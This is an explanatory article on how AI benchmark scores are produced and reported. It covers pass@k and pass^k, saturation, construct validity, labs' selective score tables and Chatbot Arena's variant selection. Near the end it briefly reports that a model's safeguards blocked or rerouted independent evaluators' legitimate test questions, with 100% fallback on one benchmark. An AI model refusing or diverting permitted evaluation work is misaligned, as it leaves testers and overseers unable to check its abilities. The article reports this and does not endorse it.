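# AI benchmark scores: how labs report them and what rising scores show about reasoning

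## What is a benchmark score, and what would count as better reasoning?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions, write code or work through a mathematics problem. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, the announcement usually includes a table of benchmark scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) identifies 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that the major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Many of these benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning, and readers take a higher score on a reasoning test to mean better reasoning. Whether they are right depends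 on how testers produce the score and on what "better reasoning" means.

### From one question to a score

A benchmark might include a primary-school question like this invented one: "A hall has 8 rows of 8 chairs. Staff take 2 chairs away from each row. How many chairs are left?" The benchmark's authors supply the reference answer, 48, which they count as correct.

The tester gives the model this question through a harness, which is the software, prompt, tools and grader that make up the test. The prompt is the text the model receives. It contains the question and instructions, such as to finish with the word "Answer" and a number. The tools might include a calculator. The tester also chooses a reasoning effort, a setting for how much text the model may generate to work on the problem before it answers. The model then writes a few lines of working and ends with "Answer: 48".

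One way to grade a model's answer is exact matching, which gives 1 if the final answer agrees with the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found exact matching in 81.3% of them, often alongside other methods. Exact matching takes little computation but is very literal, so a reply of "forty-eight" may score zero if the reference answer is "48". About 17% of the articles used a second language model as a judge, which can accept "forty-eight" but makes mistakes of its own. Those mistakes can be rare. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that most people find easy, removed each model's internal reasoning and used a judge model to grade the final answer. When another model audited the answers marked wrong, it flagged only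 3% as possibly right. A better option for code, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) made standard, is to run the program and count it as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks, but this method, like the other two, gives no marks for the working.

The last step is to average the results. If the benchmark has 250 questions and the model gets 200 right, its score is 80%. Another model can score 80% and fail on 50 entirely different questions.

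### One attempt or several

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a model can get the chairs question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a tester records six attempts, five of them correct. The tester can summarize this record with three different figures.

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Here it is 5/6, or 83%.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For *k* = 4, the tester considers every way of drawing four of the six recorded attempts. There are 15. Only one attempt failed, so every draw contains at least three successes, and pass@4 is 100%.
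- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts are correct. A draw of four now counts only if it leaves out the failure, and 5 of the 15 draws do. So pass^4 is 33%.

In general, with *n* recorded attempts of which *c* are correct, and with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Testers work this out for each question and then average over the questions.

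The 33% comes from drawing four of the six attempts without replacement, which gives the right value on average. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48% instead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this shortcut amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same recorded success can be counted more than once, as if it were a new attempt. Even without replacement, the estimate for any one question is very rough. If the sixth attempt had also succeeded, pass^4 would have risen from 33% to 100%, so the figure is worth reading only as an average over many questions.

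Which of the three matters depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can run checks on ten candidate programs needs only one that works, so pass@k fits. A company that uses a model for customer service needs it to be right every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

These figures can differ widely for current models. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), each tried eight times, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 69%, a pass@8 of 87% and a pass^8 of 44%. Models with similar pass@1 scores can also differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two weaker models, had pass@1 scores of 29% and 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks on all eight attempts, while Kimi K3 passed practically none on all eight.

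### Why the field adopted shared tests, and why they wear out

Early AI researchers often promised too much. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) tell this story in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* to explain a problem DARPA later faced. DARPA, the US military's research agency and one of the field's main funders, could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Everyone worked on the same concrete problem, built systems with the same public data, and had them scored on data the systems had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with developing the approach, first for speech recognition and machine translation.

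The method's most famous success came in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. An eight-layer neural network beat the other programs by a wide margin and, in the account of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), set off the "deep learning revolution". Language models then brought tests that look like school and university exams. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. (Human-vote leaderboards, which rank models by people's choices between two anonymous replies, are a separate kind of measure and have no reference answers.)

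Successful benchmarks tend to become saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. For years, researchers tested new techniques on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Programs now read about 99.87% of its digits correctly, and researchers learn little from the remaining errors. Saturation happens fast. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had passed 80%. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

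Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation more carefully. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's expected statistical error, then converted the result, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1. The top five models differ less as the index approaches 1. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

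That count depends on how the index estimates error. To keep very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 400 questions. With an effective size of 20, the expected error is 7.5 points, which is larger than the two-point gap, and the index is 0.93. With the full 400, the error is 1.7 points and the index falls to 0.24, which counts as low. In the paper's comparison of these two settings, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, though the ranking behind it is fairly reliable.

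If the test was a good one, saturation means that the models have learned the task. It becomes a problem when scores rise for other reasons, and competition creates many such reasons. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to guide decisions. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

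*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, and two of them fit benchmarks closely. One arises whenever a measure matches a goal imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly, and a lab that picks among trial models by test score likewise gets some that are good mainly at the test. The other arises when developers optimise models heavily for a score, which may then stop tracking ability in those models even if it tracks ability well in ordinary ones.

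Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and ImageNet was an exception for a long time. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers competed on ImageNet for nearly a decade, and that models that did better on it generally also did better elsewhere. Researchers even built a deliberately different collection of images, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. The accuracy figures, however, differed even between similar collections. Hardt is less confident about language models, because they are trained on text from across the internet and nobody outside the lab can check what that text includes. It may include the test itself, a problem known as contamination.

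### Three readings of "better reasoning"

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like intelligence and personality, which, like reasoning, nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues found that almost half of the benchmark articles that defined what they were measuring used a definition that experts dispute. They suggest that authors who cannot agree on what reasoning is should at least state what it is not, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". That is a sensible start, but someone who says that a model reasons better could still mean at least three things.

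The most modest reading is that the model **solves new problems of the same kind**. To check this, we need a held-out test, with questions the model cannot have seen because the test's makers kept them private or wrote them after its training. For the chairs question, a new problem might have 9 rows of 8 chairs. Doing about as well on new questions as on the published ones is evidence for this reading, and a clear drop is evidence against it, provided that the new questions are no harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that for an ordinary score to support this reading, the test questions must be independent of the model, sampled independently from one source, and numerous enough. Even then, the score supports a conclusion only about further questions from that source.

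A second meaning is that the model **stays correct when irrelevant details change**. Testers check this with variants, which are versions of a question that require the same logic. For example, the chairs become benches, or the question mentions that five of the chairs are blue. The answer is still 48, so a model that subtracts the five blue chairs and answers 43 fails this small test. Changing a detail that does matter tests instead whether the model notices that the problem is new. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had either answered the familiar version of a question, such as a well-known riddle, without noticing the changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

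The most demanding meaning is that the model **reaches its answers by sound steps**. The chairs question is a poor test of this. A model that misreads "2 chairs from each row" as "2 whole rows" computes 6 × 8 and also gets 48. The variants that change the chairs to benches or make them blue don't catch the mistake, because the misreading still gives 48. With 9 rows of 8, the correct answer is 54 and the misreading gives 56. Evidence of sound steps has to come from the model's working. Each step should follow from the question and the steps before it, and the answer should depend on those steps. Correct answers count as evidence against sound reasoning if the steps are wrong or don't affect the answer. A model can also work out the right result and still be marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures, mostly by small models, in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of these,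 the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one, and the grader scored all 42 simply as errors.

An accuracy figure on a published test cannot separate these cases. The following four models are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched:

| Model | Published test | New questions | Variants | Correct answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 79% | 80% | 97% |
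| B | 80% | 52% | 77% | 95% |
| C | 80% | 78% | 61% | 94% |
| D | 80% | 79% | 79% | 66% |

Model B has learned much of the published test and still answers correctly when only the names of the chairs change. Model C can answer new questions but makes mistakes when they include irrelevant details. Model D has learned shortcuts that work on this type of question and would probably fail on another type. A lab's announcement would give the same score, 80%, for all four models.

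Adding more benchmarks described as reasoning tests does not obviously help. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning tests measured something distinct, a model's rank on one should predict its rank on another better than it predicts its rank on a knowledge test, for example. But tests of different abilities often agreed about as well as tests of the same ability. Many of these tests may not measure what they were meant to, or the abilities may be distinct but improve together because larger and better-trained models get better at nearly everything. The correlations fit both explanations, and under either one, a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

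## Which results do AI labs choose to report?

AI developers probably run many more tests than they announce. They choose which scores to show customers and journalists in an announcement's score table, and how to label each test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined both choices for a year of releases.

The study covered 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The study recorded every benchmark in each model's main announcement, typically a press release or blog post. Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark, and together they included 231 different benchmarks.

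### Few tests in common

Most of these benchmarks are little help in comparing models from different developers. Only one developer reported a score for 146 of them (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common was AIME 2025, the 2025 problems from an American mathematics contest for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

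Baack and colleagues ranked the popularity of tests by √(number of developers × number of releases), because counting releases alone would favour the tests preferred by the busiest developers. A test that two developers used in 32 releases gets 8, while a test that eight developers used in 18 releases gets 12. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but 14th for closed ones.

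Cherry-picking is not the only possible explanation for these figures. The 139 releases include models that produce images, sound or video, and nobody would test a speech model on programming problems. More than a quarter of the benchmarks date from 2025 itself, so some had only a few months to appear in a second announcement. The data also cover only one year, so they can't show whether the choice of tests is becoming more scattered. Still, more than half of the announcements left out the year's most popular benchmark, and readers will often have little basis for comparing two models from their announcements alone.

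### The same test under different names

To compare the developers' labels with the tests themselves, Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as coding, mathematics and factuality, based on what each benchmark's creators say it measures. One of the three researchers did the sorting and the other two reviewed it. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than having several people sort independently.

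The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all called it a test of reasoning. xAI called it "coding" in one release and "cost-efficient intelligence" in another. Alibaba has listed it under "text" and under "post-training", which is a stage in building a model rather than an ability.

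Developers can report the same gain on a coding benchmark as better coding or better reasoning. The "reasoning" label is defensible, since writing a program that works takes reasoning, but it can mislead readers. Suppose a developer trains a model on many more programming problems and its LiveCodeBench score rises by ten points. If the developer reports this as better reasoning, readers will take it as evidence about how the model handles a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, which LiveCodeBench doesn't test.

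### Where does knowledge end and reasoning begin?

The labels are even vaguer for general tests, which cover many academic subjects at once. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind the five most popular general tests, excluding a translated version of MMLU. Of all the announcements, 74.5% used at least one of the top five general tests.

All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the boundary. MMLU, the oldest, was mainly meant to test what a model had learned from its training text and whether it could apply it. MMLU-Pro was meant to demand more reasoning. It adds six wrong options to each question and includes more college-level problems that need "deliberate reasoning", a phrase the paper doesn't explain. The extra options cut the score from pure guessing from 25% to 10%, which is useful but unrelated to reasoning.

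The papers come closest to defining "reasoning" in their analyses of mistakes. The MMLU-Pro paper reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often recalled the right facts but then made logical errors. The paper on MMMU, a test that combines text with images, describes reasoning errors in much the same way. So "reasoning" here seems to mean drawing correct inferences from facts the model already has. That is close to reaching answers by sound steps, but the benchmarks score only the final answer.

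GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, are instead meant to contain questions that a person could not answer by searching the internet, so that a model could not get by on retrieval alone. Baack and colleagues rightly object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. A melting point that appears in a single old handbook is very hard to find, but a model trained on the handbook only needs to recall it. By contrast, the question about rows of chairs requires no specialist knowledge but still takes two or three steps to answer.

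The tests also lean towards science and mathematics, some more than others. Each share below is the sum of subject figures from Baack and colleagues.

| Test | What its authors set out to do | Science, engineering and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Help researchers study how people can supervise AI whose answers they can't easily check | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test academic knowledge at its frontier | 82% |
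| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge and reasoning with images | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | Make MMLU depend more on reasoning | 48% |
| MMLU | Test knowledge across many subjects | 33% |

The figure for Humanity's Last Exam includes medicine, because the exam groups it with biology. MMMU's figure would rise to 66% if medicine were included. Baack and colleagues write that all five tests focus heavily on these subjects, which overstates the focus of MMLU but is clearly true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Developers also report scores on separate mathematics contests such as AIME. A model that improved only in mathematics and physics could therefore look much better at "reasoning" in general. Test makers favor scientific questions partly because such questions tend to have one definite answer, so this bias will be hard to remove.

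Some of the vagueness comes from the benchmarks' ambitious goals. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were designed to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level of artificial general intelligence at which a system matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework that introduced this level doesn't settle which adults to compare against or how many tasks to include. Researchers built GPQA Diamond to study supervision, but developers now use it as a general measure of how clever a model is.

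### How benchmark papers defend their tests

Developers can only choose among tests that exist, and many benchmark papers do little to show that a test measures what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues conducted the largest review of this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts picked the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Of these articles, 18.5% were about reasoning.

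Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Some of that evidence was modest, such as an explanation of why the tasks resemble real work. About 35% compared the new benchmark with similar ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% took at least some of their questions from earlier benchmarks. To compare models, 16.0% of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests.

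A benchmark can be good even if its paper doesn't justify it, so these numbers describe the papers better than the benchmarks. They are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reviewer disagreement is unlikely to explain the low share of papers with statistical tests, since checking whether a paper has them takes no subtle judgement.

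One of the review's examples concerns the very contest that developers cited most in 2025. AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made only of such problems would not predict how a model does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. (A model that can run code has an easy way around this.)

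They also examine GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school word problems, and judge it a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, but they doubt its validity as a test of logical reasoning. The GSM8K paper attributes the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score combines the two. A model can fail the chairs question because it misreads "from each row" or because it reads the question correctly but plans the calculation badly. Bean and colleagues suggest estimating how much of each skill a problem needs, which would at least show which skill had improved.

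### Tests that developers write themselves

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and these are now common in announcements. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that a developer wrote, alone or with others, and then used on its own model. Nineteen of the 36 appeared in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. Across all the benchmarks in the data, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

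A company that writes a test for its own models has a conflict of interest, because it decides which tasks to include and how to grade them, and it already knows what its models do well. It can end up with a flattering test without cheating, just by testing the abilities it has been working on, which is also a sensible thing to do.

However, some of these tests have earned wider trust. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and it became the eighth most popular benchmark of 2025. Competitors are unlikely to have adopted it if they thought it was rigged in OpenAI's favour. Adoption by competitors is a better sign of a test's quality than which company wrote it, and a test that only its maker reports deserves more suspicion.

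### One score table, row by row

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all paying users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is reserved for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has 14 tests and 15 lines of scores, because one test has two kinds of score. It compares the new models with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Leaving out the other Claude models, it looks like this:

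| Test and Anthropic's label | New Claude model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3%, Mythos | 61%, GPT-6 Cyber | – |
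| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6%, Mythos | – | – |
| De novo binder design (protein design) | 85.1%, Mythos | – | – |
| WANDR (search) | 82.1% | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work), requirements met | 66.1% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, head-to-head rating | 1785 | 1569 | 1611 |
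| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 41.3% | 20.8% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (multidisciplinary reasoning) | 74.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Chartography (chart recognition) | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted 13 of the 15 lines on which one of the new models leads. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 has the best head-to-head rating on AA-Briefcase.

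On three of the 13 lines that the new Claude model wins, though, the only competitors are other Claude models. Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven lines, but the new Claude model beats it on seven of the eight where it does, so Anthropic's lead doesn't depend on the missing scores. At least some of those scores may be missing because Anthropic was unable to test Carbon. Google had announced it less than two weeks earlier and, as Franzen notes, had opened it only to selected users. The table has no column for Meta's Muse Wonder or for any Chinese model.

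The table also doesn't list who wrote the tests. Franzen identifies the coding company Cognition as the maker of FrontierCode 2.0. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI wrote Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index. For several other tests, such as the one on protein design, readers can't tell from the table whether Anthropic wrote them.

The small print changes the meaning of some rows. On CyScenarioBench, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so 76.3% and 61% are not directly comparable. Anthropic ran the robotics test internally and used only part of OSWorld 2.1. The WANDR figure is a "relaxed" score. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. The cybersecurity and protein design scores come from Mythos, so most customers will not get that performance. Anthropic's safeguards pass many requests in these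 areas from Fable users to weaker models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by listing reasoning among the areas of improvement, but Anthropic labels only one row of the November table as reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The exam's questions were meant to be impossible to answer by searching, and a score with tools makes it harder to separate what the model worked out from what the tools supplied. The exam also has known errors in its reference answers. For Mythos 5, the June 2026 model, R&D World (2026) lists both scores from Anthropic's documents, 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. The November table gives only scores with tools. The rise from 65.6% for Fable 5.1 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2 may well reflect better reasoning, but better use of tools could also produce it.

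### Why labs drop tests and leave results out

The November table also lacks several tests that were prominent in June, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and a harder version, SWE-bench Pro. R&D World's list for Fable 5 includes scores of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* led its account of the results with SWE-bench Pro.

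Leaving out SWE-bench Verified is easy to defend, because the previous model, Mythos Preview, had already scored 93.9% and the test was close to saturated. FrontierCode 2.0 shows a clear difference between Fable 5.1, which scored 32.4%, and Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%. Saturation is a weaker explanation for leaving out SWE-bench Pro, because a fifth of its tasks were still unsolved.

New tests make it harder to follow progress over time. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the first FrontierCode in June, but that score can't be compared with scores on version 2.0. Anthropic partly solved this problem by including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the new table. It also kept some tests, including Terminal-Bench-Science, where a model has to plan and carry out a scientific investigation. The software company Vellum reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on this test and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Fable 5.2 then scored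 74.6%. Scores for three models on the same test, with the same developer's set-up, are better evidence of improvement than first place on a test that appeared last month.

Labs can also reply that an announcement is only a summary. The full results go into a system card, a long document about a model's testing and risks. Baack and colleagues left such documents out because they wanted to know how developers present models to the public. Their finding that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety therefore applies only to announcements, and they say that developers usually put such results in the longer documents.

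System cards also contain less flattering material. According to Franzen, the card for Fable 5.2 shows that on FrontierCode 2.0 the model's most expensive setting cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than the setting below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the same card on a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small variations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation describes some safety results as mixed compared with the model before it.

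So it would be unfair to say that Anthropic hides its bad results. But the score table gives only one percentage for reasoning and leaves out the remark about judgement, which is the most specific criticism of the model's reasoning.

Outside testers could fill such gaps by running the tests that a developer left out, but this has been difficult with recent Claude models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5 but could not do so fully. Its safeguards blocked some of the test questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

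## What does a rank on a human-vote leaderboard show?

On a human-vote leaderboard, members of the public write the questions and judge the answers, so a developer can't choose the tests that suit its model. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company called Arena now runs it. A high rank means voters tend to prefer a model's replies to its rivals'. Better reasoning is one possible cause, but people also vote for replies that are longer or better laid out. Developers can still choose which version of a model to enter.

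### From a vote to a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types any prompt, such as a request for a proof or a birthday poem. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the replies, calls it a tie or clicks "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the names can't influence it. The voter doesn't have to check whether either reply is correct.

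Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a single score, *s*, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. As Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Arena converts these scores to the range of Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. With *R* for the converted rating, the formula becomes

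P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a 20-point lead this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 53%. A 100-point lead gives 64%.

Leads at the top are usually much smaller than 100 points. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the text ranking for the week to September 6, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points (±5), Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 (±4), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480. By the formula, the first model would beat the 22nd in only 54% of votes, excluding ties.

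Arena has made this easier to see by showing a range of possible ranks beside each model's place. Arena explains that the best rank in the range is one more than the number of models whose error intervals lie entirely above the model's own. Models whose ranges overlap count as tied.

With a single score per model, the formula also predicts how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C, even if A and C never meet. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested such predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were about 1.37 times as one-sided as predicted, so a predicted win rate of 55% became 57%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters mainly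 when comparing a new version with the old one, because the difference in their ratings slightly understates how often voters prefer the better version.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Chatbot Arena so far. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a random sample of votes between January and March 2025 to find unreleased model variants that developers were testing under anonymous names. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they didn't release.

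This inflates ratings even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes between well-matched models give. Some variants will be lucky, and a developer that publishes only the highest rating publishes the luck too. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is 10 points multiplied by the expected highest value among *N* standard normal draws:

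| Variants tested | Expected highest draw | Expected excess in the published rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

In the September 2026 ranking, 20 points was more than the distance from first place to twelfth.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the two error intervals overlap, so the scores don't show different performance. That is correct, but a developer that could publish the 1069 and drop the 1052 would still gain from the difference.

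The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants added about 50 points. An earlier version of the paper gave 100 points for 10 variants, and Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread in the variants' scores. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. By the method in the table, Arena's 11 points corresponds to an error of about 5 points per variant, while 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points.

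A spread that wide is possible if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. Luck alone would rarely produce a 38-point gap. When variants really differ, the winner keeps most of its lead as new votes arrive, because voters do like it more. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit if the developer wants a model that voters like more. But the rating is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the developer chose the variant for its appeal to voters.

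Several of the critics had a stake in the leaderboard because they worked at Cohere, which had models on it. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. They disclose this in the paper.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta took the selection of variants further in April 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, in which Meta advertised a leaderboard rating of 1417. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

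After users asked questions, the leaderboard's operator published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the downloadable version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the downloadable version was in 32nd place by April 12. It adds that models' scores often differed only marginally, so 32nd place makes the model look worse than it was.

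Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But customers who chose the downloadable model because of the 1417 score were relying on votes for a different model.

### Learning from the leaderboard's own prompts

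A developer whose model takes part in a contest also receives the user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of contests its models played. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings their total for open models to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large labs submit more models because they build more.

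To test whether arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The copies differed only in how much of their final training data came from the arena. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare each copy's replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
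|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain as much in live voting. The objection is fair, and the result is no reason to expect arena data to double a leading model's share of real votes. The extra data greatly improved the model's results with an AI judge on arena-style prompts, but its scores on MMLU's exam questions stayed flat. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out some improvement in reasoning.

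Old prompts can help with future ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

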